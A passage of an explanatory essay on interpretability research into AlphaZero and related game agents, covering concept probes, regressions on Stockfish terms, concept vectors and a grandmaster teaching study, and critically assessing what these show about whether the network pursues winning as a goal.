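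Both gaps are in the direction Kramnik described, but they are small. By the formula above, 365 and 343 points correspond to scores of 89.1% and 87.8%, and 152 and 123 points to 70.6% and 67.0%. In a 100-game match, chance alone would often move the score by two or three percentage points. Sorting openings into tactical and positional is also a matter of judgment, and a quiet opening can lead to a sharp middlegame. McGrath and colleagues call the matches "circumstantial evidence".

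Kramnik's assessment is better evidence because it agrees with measurements he had not seen, but it rests on one expert and one training run. It also concerns moves, which AlphaZero normally chooses with search. A version that judges attacks better may have a better value head, or its policy head may direct the search to the right defence sooner.

### What changes from one run to the next

To find out how much of this history was accidental, McGrath and colleagues trained AlphaZero again from other seeds, the numbers that determine its random starting parameters. The concepts developed in much the same way in the second network they probed, but the openings varied more. The clearest case is the Ruy Lopez, which begins 1. e4 e5 2. Nf3 Nc6 3. Bb5. Black has two main replies: 3… a6, the traditional choice, and 3… Nf6, the Berlin Defence, which Kramnik was the first to champion at the top level.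 Many players now consider them equally good. The policy heads of four fully trained networks gave them these probabilities:

| Run | 3… a6 | 3… Nf6 | 3… Bc5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89.2% | 5.5% | 0.7% |
| 2 | 2.0% | 92.8% | 0.8% |
| 3 | 4.6% | 88.9% | 1.3% |
| 4 | 85.8% | 7.7% | 1.3% |

Every run gave one move a higher probability than the others, and the most probable move was settled early in training. In its account of the research, ChessBase concludes that there is no "unique" good chess player.

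The search formula may explain why a run commits itself in this way. If two moves have the same average value, the search tries the one with the larger p/(1 + n), where p is the policy head's probability and n is the number of earlier visits. The visits end up roughly in proportion to the existing probabilities, and because the policy head is trained to match the visits, training reproduces the existing split. If one move gained a lead by luck, nothing would pull the two back towards equality, so the lead would tend to persist.

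This limits what anyone can infer about a goal from the network's preferences. All four runs had the same rules and the same training target. If the two replies are equally good, a preference of 92.8% to 2.0% reflects how that particular run went rather than a difference in the chance of winning.

The step counts in the timetable also depend on the training settings, as McGrath and colleagues note. A training step is an arbitrary unit, and doubling the number of positions in each step would probably change every count. AlphaZero also learns from fast games with randomness added to encourage exploration, so the researchers warn against reading much into its preference for 1. d4 late in training. Hammersborg and Strümke (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning in an Adaptable Chess Environment for Detecting Human-understandable Concepts*, published code for training and probing small self-play agents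 on chess boards of different sizes. Other groups could use such agents to test, with little compute, how far the timetable shifts. The order in which concepts appear, with material before king safety, is likely to change less than the step counts.

### Probes and tests in Hex

McGrath and colleagues probed the network without search, so their data cannot show whether search used a concept before the network represented it. Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, compared search's use of concepts with the network's representation of them in a simpler game, Hex. Players take turns placing a stone of their colour on any empty cell of a board of hexagons. Black wins by connecting the top and bottom edges with an unbroken chain of stones, White by connecting the left and right, and there are no draws.

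The agent came from earlier work by Andy Jones and used AlphaZero's method on a 9×9 board. It was far smaller than AlphaZero, with eight layers of 512 units, and searched 64 nodes per move. Lovering and colleagues examined 21 checkpoints and nine concepts from guides for human players. The simplest is the bridge, two stones that do not touch but both border the same two empty cells. If the opponent takes one of those cells, the player can take the other, so the stones are effectively connected. Two of the nine are negative concepts, which mark cells where a stone would be wasted.

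For each concept, the researchers generated 2,500 boards, some with the pattern and some with the same stones scattered. They fitted a linear probe to each layer to tell the two apart. As a control, they rearranged the cells of every board in the same random way and fitted the probes again. The shuffled boards contain the same information but don't make sense as Hex positions, so the difference in accuracy, called selectivity, shows how much the network's knowledge of the game contributes to the probes' accuracy.

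Lovering and colleagues tested whether the agent also uses the concepts. For each one, they built 100 boards on which a player has to use the pattern or lose. In the bridge test, White plays in one of the two cells, and Black has to answer in the other. For the negative concepts, the agent passed if it avoided the useless cells for the rest of the game.

The tests had to force a decision because the agent often delays when it is winning. In one position, a single move ends the game, but the search usually chose another move that wins a turn later. In a second position, the agent took more moves than necessary in 49 of 100 games. The loss function does not reward quick wins, and the values of nearly all the moves were close to 1. An agent that cared only about the result would behave this way, but so would one whose estimates were too close to the maximum to distinguish the moves. The full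 agent made these choices, so they are weak evidence about the network alone.

By the end of training, the agent used all seven positive concepts to win. It did worse on the negative concepts and still played useless moves in about a quarter of those tests. Such a move makes no difference when the result is already certain, so the agent may represent the cells as useless and still fill them.

Test results began to improve about halfway through training, and the full agent passed more often than the policy head alone. Lovering and colleagues also compared the first checkpoint at which each measure rose 5% above its starting level, and the behavioural tests reached it before the probes. They conclude that search finds the concepts first and the network learns them later, as the policy head is trained to match the search.

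The order is less certain than this suggests. A 5% rise in games won and a 5% rise in probe accuracy are different quantities, and a linear probe can miss information stored in another form. The study also includes no causal test, such as checking whether the agent fails on the same boards as the probe. Every positive test takes place when a win is imminent. Lovering and colleagues acknowledge that one general skill, interrupting a chain that is about to win, could be enough to pass them all, although results varied somewhat between concepts.

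On such boards, the search can find the winning reply without the concept of a bridge, because its simulations can reach the end of the game within a few moves and the coded rules determine who won. Even so, the agent did not improve until halfway through training, which suggests that a search of 64 nodes needed some guidance from the network. The correct move also began to stand out in the policy head's output well before it became the first choice, which supports the same conclusion. Search and network probably improved together, with search slightly ahead.

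Lovering and colleagues also found that the probes did best in the final layers when completing a pattern would win the game at once, and in the middle layers when the same pattern was useful but not decisive. This resembles the chess results, in which mate threats become easier to decode all the way to the last block. The late layers may represent what decides the game, or they may simply detect long chains, because the researchers made a pattern decisive by connecting it to the edges of the board. The Hex network also lacks AlphaZero's convolutions and had to learn which cells are neighbours, so the difference between its layers may not carry over to chess.

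### How search can teach the network

The general idea predates the Hex study. *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (Anthony, Tian and Barber, 2017) describes a training loop with an expert and an apprentice. The expert is a tree search that works out strong moves in one position at a time. The apprentice is a network that learns to imitate those moves and generalises them to other positions. The improved network then guides the next round of search. *Policy Gradient Search* (2019) describes AlphaZero as an instance of the same scheme and stresses that search finds good moves in a single position but retains nothing that applies elsewhere.

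Anthony and colleagues tested both halves of the loop in Hex. They trained a network on moves chosen by a plain tree search, which ran 10,000 simulations per move without a network to guide it. After four batches of 100,000 moves, the network played about as well in a single pass as the search did with 10,000 simulations, winning 87 of 162 games against it. They then used the network to guide the search, and the guided version beat the plain one in 97% of games. Doubling the number of simulations in the plain search gave it a win rate of only 56%.

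In chess, the same loop would begin with search and the coded rules. Early in training, the network's values are close to noise, and the only reliable information comes from simulations and games that reach checkmate or a draw. Weak players leave pieces where the opponent can take them, and the side with more pieces wins more often, so the value head can reduce its error by tracking material. Once it does, search can identify a good capture several moves before the end of the game, and the policy head learns to propose such captures. Both sides then stop giving pieces away, so other things decide the games, such as whether an attack on the king succeeds, and training begins to reward knowledge of those.

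This account fits the sequence Kramnik described and the fact that the openings appeared late. It is still a reconstruction, because the only direct comparison of search and network over time comes from the small Hex agent.

### A fixed target and a changing evaluation

Throughout training, the value head's target was the result of the game, while the content of its evaluation changed from a rough count of material to a judgement of which sacrifices work. The target stayed the same because it was set by the scoring rules and the loss function, which are outside the network. Its constancy therefore doesn't show that the network had winning as a constant goal and chess knowledge only as a means. The network's evaluation can improve without any part of it representing winning in general, as long as training with those rules and that loss function keeps correcting its errors.

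The target also changed more during training than the formula implies. Neumann and Gros (2024), in *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, studied agents trained by AlphaZero's method on four simpler games, including checkers and the African game Oware. Near the end of a game, the result is practically decided, so the correct value of a position barely changes during training. The value of an opening position depends on how the players continue, so it shifts as they improve. The largest Oware agent got steadily better at evaluating late positions, but its evaluations of early ones improved at first and then got worse. Neumann and Gros suggest that the shifting targets may have caused this decline.

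The evaluation of a chess position can therefore change even if the goal and the accuracy of the forecast stay the same. Suppose an attack wins 70% of self-play games at 32,000 steps, against an equally trained defender, and loses the rest. The correct value is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. If better defence later cuts the success rate to 40%, the correct value becomes −0.2. Kramnik found that the 32,000-step version overestimated its attacks in games against a stronger opponent, but the same estimates may have been about right for games against itself.

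The shift from material to king safety does not show what any single checkpoint pursued. Training changes whichever parameters lead to errors, so the same shift would appear whether the checkpoints used their rules of thumb to estimate the result or pursued them for their own sake. Distinguishing these possibilities would require testing a single checkpoint in positions where its rules of thumb conflict with winning.

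## How far human concepts account for AlphaZero's evaluation

A linear probe can find king safety in a block even if the value head never uses that information. To study what the value head uses, McGrath and colleagues computed human concepts for each position and tried to predict v, the value head's output, from them. If a few human concepts reproduced v closely, v would amount to a formula like Stockfish's with different weights.

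### The reverse experiment

The prediction, v̂, has the form

v̂ = tanh(w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + b)

where the c's are a position's concept values from the point of view of the player to move, the w's are weights and b is a constant. The tanh function squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. It barely changes small numbers and flattens out for large ones. The value head's own last step is also a tanh. McGrath and colleagues fitted the weights separately for each checkpoint, using 100,000 positions, and left the network unchanged.

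Suppose the concepts are the differences in the number of each piece, and the fit has produced these invented weights: 0.2 for a pawn, 0.6 for a knight or bishop, 1.0 for a rook and 1.8 for a queen, with b = 0.05. The player to move has a rook where the opponent has a bishop, and one pawn fewer. Then

v̂ = tanh(1.0 − 0.6 − 0.2 + 0.05) = tanh(0.25) ≈ 0.24

If the value head returns 0.40 for this position, the absolute error is 0.16. The fitting procedure adjusts the weights to minimize the average of these errors.

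In this example, an extra queen would raise the prediction from 0.24 to 0.97, but a second would add only 0.03. Extra material hardly matters once a win is almost certain, and the tanh reproduces this effect without any concept that represents winning.

McGrath and colleagues minimised absolute rather than squared errors because squared errors made the piece weights systematically too low. Half-finished exchanges probably caused this. For example, in ten positions where the player to move is a queen behind, the value head might return −0.9 in nine and 0 in the tenth, where the player can recapture. The single prediction that minimises squared error across all ten is the mean, −0.81, which makes the queen look less valuable because of one unusual position, whereas minimising absolute error gives the median, −0.9.

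### Piece values

The simplest version of the experiment used only the differences in pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens as concepts. McGrath and colleagues left out positions where the two sides had the same pieces, since these contain no information about what a piece is worth. They divided each piece's weight by the pawn's. After 128,000 training steps, the results were close to the conventional values of 9 for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight and 1 for a pawn.

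AlphaZero had no access to these values, so the agreement shows that its evaluation responds to material much as human players would expect. The agreement is weaker evidence about how the network computes v. The conventional values roughly summarise how much each piece improves the chance of winning, and training pushed v towards the expected result. Any accurate forecast of chess results should therefore give similar weights, whatever computation produces it. *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* (2020) had already used a similar method to estimate piece values, fitting to the results of AlphaZero's games rather than to the value head's output.

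### Six Stockfish terms

The larger version used six of Stockfish 8's terms: material, imbalance, king safety, mobility, threats and space. The terms have very different ranges, so McGrath and colleagues divided each one by its standard deviation, a measure of how much it typically varies. Each weight is then the effect of a typical-sized change in its term.

The preprint and the journal version describe the results differently:

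| Term | Preprint | Journal version |
|---|---|---|
| Material | Becomes important at about 16,000 steps | Differs from zero at 2,000 steps |
| King safety, threats, mobility | Become important from about 32,000 steps | Differ from zero only after 8,000 steps and rise substantially from 32,000 |
| Space | Stays small | Differs from zero at 2,000 steps |
| Imbalance | Slightly negative | Small at 32,000 steps, then back to about zero |

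Much of the disagreement between the two versions probably comes from the threshold. The journal version combines fits from three training runs and identifies when a weight first becomes statistically distinguishable from zero, which can happen long before the weight has much effect on v. In both versions, material comes before king safety, threats and mobility, which matches the order Kramnik saw in the games.

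ChessBase adds that the weight of material later declined while the weights of king safety and other concepts rose. The weights also depend on how confident the value head is. If a checkpoint returns 0.10 for an extra rook and a later one returns 0.76, the rook's weight rises from about 0.1 to 1.0. Growing confidence would raise all the weights together, so it cannot explain why one fell while others rose. The balance between the concepts must have changed too.

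The result for imbalance agrees with the probes of the last block, which also suggested that imbalance plays no direct role in the evaluation. Imbalance overlaps with material, so its slightly negative weight in the preprint may only correct for value already included in the material term. The weight does not mean that the network counts a bishop pair as a disadvantage.

### The missing measure of fit

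McGrath and colleagues mention 30,000 test positions for this experiment in the preprint, but they report no measure of how accurately the concepts predict v, such as r² or average error, in either the preprint or the main text of the journal article. The error bars in the journal's plots show how much the weights vary between fits and training runs, and the weights could be consistent even if the predictions were poor.

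Without a measure of fit, the weights cannot show how much of AlphaZero's evaluation the human concepts account for. Suppose one network computes its value from the six terms alone, and another adds a large contribution from patterns that have no human name and no correlation with the six terms. A regression would find about the same weights for both. But if the unnamed patterns caused three times as much variance as the six terms, r² would be about 1 for the first network and 0.25 for the second.

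The r² of 0.75 for Stockfish's total score measures how well a block's activations predict that score, so it doesn't show how much of v the score accounts for. The activations could contain all of Stockfish's score along with a great deal of other information that also affects v.

### Why the weights are hard to interpret

Even a good fit would leave the individual weights uncertain, because chess advantages tend to occur together. A player with an extra queen, for example, usually has more mobility and more threats. If material and mobility are both 1 in most positions, weights of 0.6 and 0.1 give the same total in those positions, 0.7, as weights of 0.4 and 0.3. Only positions where the two concepts differ can distinguish the formulas, and if there are few of these, chance variation in the data determines how the weight is divided. A concept's weight can also include the effect of something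 missing from the list. If the network responded to weak squares near the king, for example, some of the effect could show up under king safety or threats.

The positions come from human games, where players choose what positions to enter. A strong player who is a knight down and has not resigned often has something in return, such as an attack. The fit therefore measures what a knight is worth in such positions, which may differ from its worth in AlphaZero's own games. Human games also contain few positions where a large advantage is not enough to win, so these have almost no influence on the weights.

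The formula also leaves out interactions, apart from some that Stockfish built into the terms themselves. Suppose an attack succeeds only if the attacker has enough pieces nearby and the enemy king has no pawn shelter. Either condition alone is worth nothing, and the two together are worth 1. If all four combinations are equally common, the sum with the smallest squared error is

−0.25 + 0.5 × (pieces nearby) + 0.5 × (no shelter)

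This gives each condition a weight of 0.5, although neither has any value by itself. Its r² is 0.67, so a reader could easily mistake it for a decent explanation.

### What the same method found in Stockfish's network

Researchers outside DeepMind cannot measure the missing fit on AlphaZero, but they can on Stockfish's network. Pálsson and Björnsson (2023), in *Unveiling Concepts Learned by a World-Class Chess-Playing Agent*, studied Stockfish 14.1, which contained both the handwritten formula and the neural network that later replaced it. They took 100,000 positions from a dataset generated by Leela Chess Zero, scored each with both evaluations, and fitted a weighted sum of the formula's 13 terms to the network's output.

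*Explaining Intelligent Game-Playing Agents* (Pálsson, 2024) describes AlphaZero's network as large and Stockfish's as small, with a value output but no move probabilities. Stockfish's network also learns by supervised learning from labelled positions, not from its own games. In such training, the label can be the game's result or a strong engine's evaluation after a deep search. A network trained on an engine's evaluations may inherit that engine's rules of thumb, whereas AlphaZero's value head learned only from results. Stockfish's network also has a direct path to the output for piece-square values, numbers that depend only on which piece stands on which square, which makes it easy for the network to add up material.

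Fitting piece counts alone to either of Stockfish's evaluations gave roughly the conventional piece values. Pálsson and Björnsson also fitted the values separately for different stages of the game, and found that pieces other than pawns lost value relative to a pawn as pieces left the board. A single set of values for all positions, like the one for AlphaZero, would average over any such changes.

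The comparison of the 13 terms uses Shapley values, which divide the credit for a prediction among correlated concepts. The method adds the concepts to the fit one at a time, measures how much each raises r², and averages these increases over different orders. In a made-up example, material alone gives an r² of 0.50, mobility alone gives 0.20, and both together give 0.55. Material adds 0.50 if it comes first and 0.35 if it comes second, so its share is the average, 0.425. Mobility's share is 0.125, and the two shares add up to 0.55.

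The table lists eight of the 13 terms. "Winnable" lowers the score in endgames that are hard to win despite an advantage, such as queen against rook.

| Term | Stockfish's network | Handwritten formula |
|---|---|---|
| Material | 0.412 | 0.573 |
| Winnable | 0.187 | 0.147 |
| Passed pawns | 0.055 | 0.045 |
| Imbalance | 0.040 | 0.076 |
| Mobility | 0.023 | 0.035 |
| King safety | 0.019 | 0.086 |
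| Threats | 0.004 | 0.012 |
| Space | 0.002 | 0.008 |

The 13 shares add up to 1 for the handwritten formula, because it is the sum of these terms, but only to about 0.75 for the network. Pálsson and Björnsson also state that the terms explain less than 50% of the variation in the network's output, and they do not reconcile the two figures. By either figure, a weighted sum of human concepts leaves out at least a quarter of the evaluation, even in a small network with a direct path for material. That share could be higher or lower for AlphaZero.

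The winnable term has the second-largest share. It corrects for cases where an advantage is unlikely to lead to a win. The network seems to learn something like this correction, because probes predicted the term more than four times as accurately from the first hidden layer as from the input. A network whose evaluation predicts the game's result would need such a correction. But Stockfish's programmers wrote it as a list of rules about particular endgames, and a network could also learn it as a set of separate rules.

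King safety has a small share in the network, less than a quarter of its share in the formula. To find out why, Pálsson and Björnsson inspected positions where the two evaluations disagreed about which side had a clear advantage. The formula often overestimated the danger of an immediate attack on the king by a rook or queen, while the network evaluated such attacks more realistically. The network also did better with forks, mating attacks and pawns about to promote. Pálsson and Björnsson conclude that it evaluates king safety differently from the formula, and more effectively. The same could be true of AlphaZero, so a small weight for one of Stockfish's terms is poor evidence that AlphaZero's network lacks the concept.

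Stockfish's network detects these tactics although it was trained only to evaluate positions, not to choose moves. Training on values alone can therefore produce some of the apparent look-ahead that McGrath and colleagues found in AlphaZero, so finding it there does not show that it came from training the policy head.

### Testing a concept by withholding it

*Empirical Evaluation of Concept Probing for Game-Playing Agents* (Pálsson and Björnsson, 2024), a follow-up on Stockfish 15.1, tested whether probe accuracy indicates how much a network relies on a concept. Pálsson and Björnsson retrained the network six times, each time leaving out every training position that contained a particular concept. Each retrained version then played 9,000 games against the regular one.

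| Withheld concept | Loss in Elo points |
|---|---|
| Only one side has a queen | 31.6 |
| Only one side has a bishop pair | 21.7 |
| Only one side has a rook pair | 11.7 |
| Only one side has a knight pair | 10.0 |
| Each side has one bishop, on opposite colours | 6.7 |
| Exactly five pawns on dark squares | 1.8 |

The last concept was deliberately useless, and its effect was not statistically significant. Across the six concepts, the accuracy of a linear probe correlated at 0.69 with the loss in strength. But withholding the bishop pair lowered strength by about twice as many points as withholding the knight pair, even though probes could detect the two almost equally well.

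The regressions reflected the changes in training more directly. A version trained without positions in which only one side had a queen valued the queen about half a pawn lower. Another, trained without positions in which one side had a bishop-pair advantage, undervalued the second bishop. Fitted weights can reveal real differences in what a network has learned, despite the problems of interpreting them.

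Six concepts are too few for a precise correlation, and Pálsson and Björnsson acknowledge that removing positions may also remove other knowledge. Nobody has published a similar experiment on AlphaZero. It would require repeating the self-play training.

### Two evaluators with the same results

Better measurements of this kind would still leave open whether the network has a separate notion of winning. Two toy evaluators, the adder and the forecaster, show why. Both represent material, king safety and threats, and both return the value

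v = tanh(0.8 × material + 0.4 × king safety + 0.3 × threats)

The adder and the forecaster choose moves differently. The adder gives each move points for the changes it makes: 0.8 for each unit of material, 0.4 for king safety and 0.3 for threats. These weights are separate from the ones that produce v and only happen to be equal to them. The forecaster combines the three concepts into a single internal number, r, which is its estimate of the result. It uses r to compute v. To choose a move, it works out what r would be after each one and picks the move with the highest r.

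Suppose the player to move can either grab a pawn and expose the king, or bring the king to safety:

| Position | Material | King safety | Threats | r | v |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 1 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.54 |
| After grabbing the pawn | 2 | −2 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.66 |
| After securing the king | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.76 |

The adder gives the pawn grab 0.2 points and the king move 0.4. The forecaster gives them 0.8 and 1.0. Both choose the king move, which secures the king, and they also choose the same move as each other in every other position.

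A regression like McGrath and colleagues' would give weights of 0.8, 0.4 and 0.3 for both evaluators, with a perfect fit. Linear probes would recover all three concepts from both. A probe for r would also succeed on both, even though the adder contains no such number, because the probe is itself a weighted sum and can combine the three concepts. A sparse probe could distinguish these two evaluators, because it would need three weights for the adder and only one for the forecaster. But the number of weights would not identify an estimate of the result in AlphaZero, where the estimate could be spread over hundreds of activations.

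The accuracy of the fit would not distinguish an adder from a forecaster either. If the adder used thousands of rules that have no human names, and the forecaster derived r from the same rules, both would give a low r². How far human concepts explain v is a separate question from whether an estimate of the result guides the choice of move. McGrath and colleagues' regression addresses only the first question, since it predicts the value head's output and does not involve the policy head.

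The evaluators do respond differently to internal changes. If an experimenter reverses the sign of r in the forecaster, the forecaster takes the pawn, because −0.8 is higher than −1.0, and it prefers the worst move in every position. Its representations of material, king safety and threats remain intact. No single number in the adder would have this effect if reversed. Reversing the sum behind its v leaves its moves unchanged, and the experimenter would have to reverse each of its preferences separately to make it play to lose.

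## Concepts extracted from AlphaZero's search

The adder and the forecaster differ only in their choice of moves, which the probes and regressions don't measure. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) studied that choice in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*. They compared lines of play that AlphaZero's search preferred with lines it rejected, and looked for differences in the network's activations that could explain the preference. The journal version, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025), gives raw counts from an experiment with four grandmasters.

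The search selects the lines, so the preferences belong to the full system. The concepts are patterns in the activations of the network.

### Finding a concept vector

Like McGrath and colleagues' linear probes, a concept vector v gives each activation in a layer a weight. The weighted sum v·z is the concept's score in a position with activations z. Schut and colleagues fit the weights differently, by minimising only their total size, |v₁| + |v₂| + …, subject to conditions given by the data. The problem is convex, so a solution that no small change can improve is also the best one overall.

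The researchers first checked the method on concepts that people had already labelled. Lichess' blog post *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero* lists these as piece types, Stockfish's terms, openings, and themes from the Strategic Test Suite, a collection of chess puzzles. For each concept, the vector had to distinguish a set of positions with the concept from a set without it.

To find concepts without labels, the researchers turned to the search tree. They took the line that AlphaZero preferred from some position and a line that it rejected, and required

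v·z⁺ₜ ≥ v·z⁻ₜ for every step t

where z⁺ₜ stands for the activations t moves into the preferred line and z⁻ₜ for those at the same depth in the rejected one. As written, a vector of zeros meets every condition at no cost, so a practical version needs a minimum margin. The following invented example has three activations, two steps and a margin of 1.

| Step | Preferred line | Rejected line | Difference |
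|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1.5, 2, 0) | (1, 1, 1) | (0.5, 1, −1) |
| 2 | (1.5, 0, 3) | (1, 1, 1) | (0.5, −1, 2) |

Only the first activation is higher in the preferred line at both steps. The vector (2, 0, 0) meets both conditions, since 2 × 0.5 = 1, and its weights add up to 2. Without the first activation, the smallest possible total is 5, from the vector (0, 3, 2). The method therefore selects only the first activation.

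Some preferences are close to arbitrary, so the researchers used a rejected line only if it fell short by at least 0.20 in value, at least 10% in visits, or both. They reversed the inequality for plans that work by preventing something, such as the loss of a piece. If a concept mattered only to the player who was choosing, they applied the conditions to every second position.

A real layer can have 16,384 activations, and a pair of lines gives only a few conditions, so many vectors will fit by accident. Press and Golubev (2026), in *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, show how easily this happens when they compare good and bad continuations from outside an engine. In one case, the feature "Black has a pawn on d6" separated the two sets of positions perfectly, but it also held in very similar positions where the advantage had gone. Schut and colleagues reduce the risk by adding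 rejected lines that branch off from the preferred line at later moves, so fewer vectors fit because of incidental differences.

More importantly here, the method could also rediscover the network's estimate of the result as a supposedly new chess concept. The search prefers lines with higher values, so if the network has activations that track the expected result, a vector that reads them would meet the conditions in nearly every position, at least on the choosing player's turns. The journal article describes no comparison between the concept vectors and v, so this possibility remains open.

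A study of Leela Chess Zero offers weak evidence in the other direction. In *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents*, Poupart (2024) trained a linear probe to tell preferred from rejected lines. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.58, where guessing gives about 0.5. The probe should have scored higher if the network's activations contained an easily readable estimate of the game's result. However, the probe used features from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-describes the activations with a small number of active features, and that step may have lost the estimate.

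### Chess knowledge inside the value head

Schut and colleagues measured how well the vectors for labelled concepts worked in several late layers. The preprint gives these test accuracies for the last shared layer and the first layer of the value head:

| Concepts | Last shared layer (16,384 numbers) | Value head (64 numbers) |
|---|---|---|
| Pieces | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Stockfish terms | 0.76 | 0.75 |

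A coin toss between a position with the concept and one without it would score 0.5.

The value head's first layer has one number per square, each a combination of the shared layer's 256 activations at that square. A layer of 256 numbers follows, and then v. The value head's first layer has only 1/256 as many numbers as the shared layer, but accuracy is only 0.01 lower.

Probes in the value head identify the pieces too well for the shared blocks to have passed it only an estimate of the result. An estimate of 0.5 fits a middlegame with queens as well as an endgame without them. The journal version also reports that, across a large sample of positions, the 64 numbers varied in 64 independent directions, the maximum possible, and the 256 numbers after them in 86 to 88. Copies of a single estimate would vary in only one. But this count, the rank, includes even tiny variations, so most of those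 directions may hardly affect v.

Most likely, much of the conversion from chess features to an expected result happens inside the value head. The policy head branches off before this, so it doesn't receive the result of that conversion. If the network has no earlier estimate of the expected result, the policy head ranks moves without one, as the adder does.

The figures do not rule out an earlier estimate, though. Training does not reward a network for deleting information it no longer uses. The shared blocks could have already computed an estimate of the result, and the 64 numbers could still encode pieces and strategic features alongside it. The accuracies in the table would look the same.

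The Stockfish accuracy of 0.76 should also be interpreted cautiously, because it is about halfway between guessing and perfection and covers a group of terms, so it can hide large differences among them. McGrath and colleagues found that a linear probe could no longer predict imbalance by the last block, but the group's average could still be fair.

*Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025) reports that a 270-million-parameter transformer that plays at grandmaster level represents human concepts less accurately in its deeper layers. Early layers represented ideas such as control of the centre and knight outposts with up to 85% accuracy, compared with 50% to 65% in deeper layers. The transformer and AlphaZero have different architectures, and the studies of them examined different concepts, so the comparison shows only that a strong chess network's late layers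 can be quite different from AlphaZero's.

### Amplifying a concept

Schut and colleagues tested whether the vectors affect AlphaZero's play. They shifted a position's activations in the direction of a concept vector and let the remaining layers compute the move probabilities as usual. This raised AlphaZero's score on puzzles whose solutions require that concept.

Probes cannot provide this kind of evidence. The board stayed the same, so the experiment avoids the pinned-queen problem, in which every edit to a position changes several concepts at once. The added direction affects later layers in a way that improves the choice of move. Researchers have since used the same technique, known as steering, on Leela.

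The test does not show whether a network values a concept for its own sake or as a means of winning. In a strategic puzzle, the move that fits the theme also gives the best chance of winning, so amplifying the concept of space would improve the network's play in either case.

The measurements also stop at the policy head's output, so they do not cover v. Even a rise in v would do little to distinguish the adder from the forecaster, because both count king safety towards v. A more informative experiment would locate an estimate of the result in the shared blocks, then amplify a concept while holding that estimate fixed. The chosen move could then change in the adder but not in the forecaster, where every preference passes through r.

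### Teachability and novelty

To find unlabelled concepts, the researchers selected positions from AlphaZero's own games where two versions of it, 75 Elo points apart, disagreed about the best move. They chose these positions so that the concepts would be ones AlphaZero learned late in training. The search produced many candidate vectors, but a large share were useless beyond a single position, so the researchers used two filters to reduce the number.

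The teachability filter uses an earlier checkpoint as a student. Schut and colleagues chose the latest checkpoint that picked the same top move as the finished network in fewer than 20% of a concept's test positions. They trained the student to match the finished network's move probabilities on other positions with that concept, called prototypes, and then tested it on prototypes it had not seen. As a control, they trained the same student on random positions from AlphaZero's games. Students trained on prototypes improved more. After 50 passes through a small set, they reached a level that would have taken 10,000 to 250,000 training steps of self-play. The filter eliminated 97.6% of the candidates.

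The student was trained only on the teacher's move probabilities, not on game results. Learning a concept can therefore make a network play better without giving it any new information about who wins. Game results still influenced the student indirectly, because they had shaped the teacher's move probabilities during self-play.

The novelty filter tests whether a concept vector fits AlphaZero's games better than human ones. Schut and colleagues collected the activations that each set of games produces in the network and found the main directions in which they vary. They then rebuilt each concept vector from each set's directions, using the same number from both. A concept passed if AlphaZero's directions gave the smaller error no matter how many were used. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts, so about 17 of every 1,000 candidates passed both filters.

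Both filters favour concepts that are unusual for a person or hard for a weaker version of AlphaZero. The surviving examples show how AlphaZero can play, but they are weak evidence of how often it gives up material or weakens its king.

### The grandmaster study

The researchers then tested whether people could learn the concepts. According to Lichess, the players were Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. In the first phase, each player received four puzzles for each of three or four concepts and wrote down a move and some thoughts. In the second, they saw the same puzzles again with AlphaZero's preferred lines. In the third, they solved new puzzles for the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which puzzles shared a concept.

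Each player saw 36 to 48 puzzles, including the second phase, which repeated the puzzles from the first. The scores are based on 12 to 16 puzzles before the lesson and about as many after it.

| Grandmaster | Before | After | Published gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | 25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 16 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | 6 |

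The gain of 6 percentage points in the last row is inconsistent with its scores, since a rise from 6 of 16 to 7 of 15 is about 9 points. A rise to 7 of 16 would match a gain of 6. Altogether, the players found AlphaZero's move in 13 of 52 puzzles before the lesson and 24 of 51 after it.

The journal article reports an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12, which looks too small. Scores rose for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level for three and fell for two. Even the least varied gains that fit those counts and that average would have a standard error of about 0.32. The average would then be less than three standard errors above zero, rather than seven. That still suggests an improvement, but with much less certainty.

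The study had no control group. The players served as their own baseline, so the study can't separate the effect of learning a concept from practice, or from luck in how the puzzles were divided between the phases. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the lesson may have primed players to look for counterintuitive moves in general, although they think players of this strength are less susceptible. A control group could have seen AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated puzzles in the middle phase. The student networks had a control of this kind. *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025) describes a chess-teaching experiment with two comparison groups, one given no explanations and the other given placebo explanations with no useful content.

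Lichess argues that strong players often see a familiar idea in a position but reject it because they miss a move several steps later. If so, the grandmasters' first answers may reflect weaker calculation than AlphaZero's rather than a missing concept. The scoring cannot distinguish these explanations because it records only whether the player chose AlphaZero's move.

Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept, and it is reasonable evidence that prototypes share something an expert can pick up. It provides no evidence on whether AlphaZero's evaluation favors the concept for itself or because it helps win the game.

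### A queen sacrifice that depends on one pawn

One of the puzzles shows how far AlphaZero's choices can depart from a count of material. On White's ninth move, the grandmaster chose Be3, which develops a bishop towards the centre. AlphaZero plays the bishop to g5 instead. Black can attack it by advancing a pawn to h6, and the bishop then retreats to e3. The resulting position is the one the grandmaster wanted, except that Black's pawn is on h6 instead of h7.

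In the continuation that AlphaZero calculated, the players exchange knights on d4 and White's queen captures a pawn there. Black then moves a knight to g4, which exposes the queen to a bishop. White takes the knight, Black captures the queen, and White takes the bishop. By the conventional values, White has given up a queen worth 9 points for a knight, a bishop and a pawn worth 7 in total.

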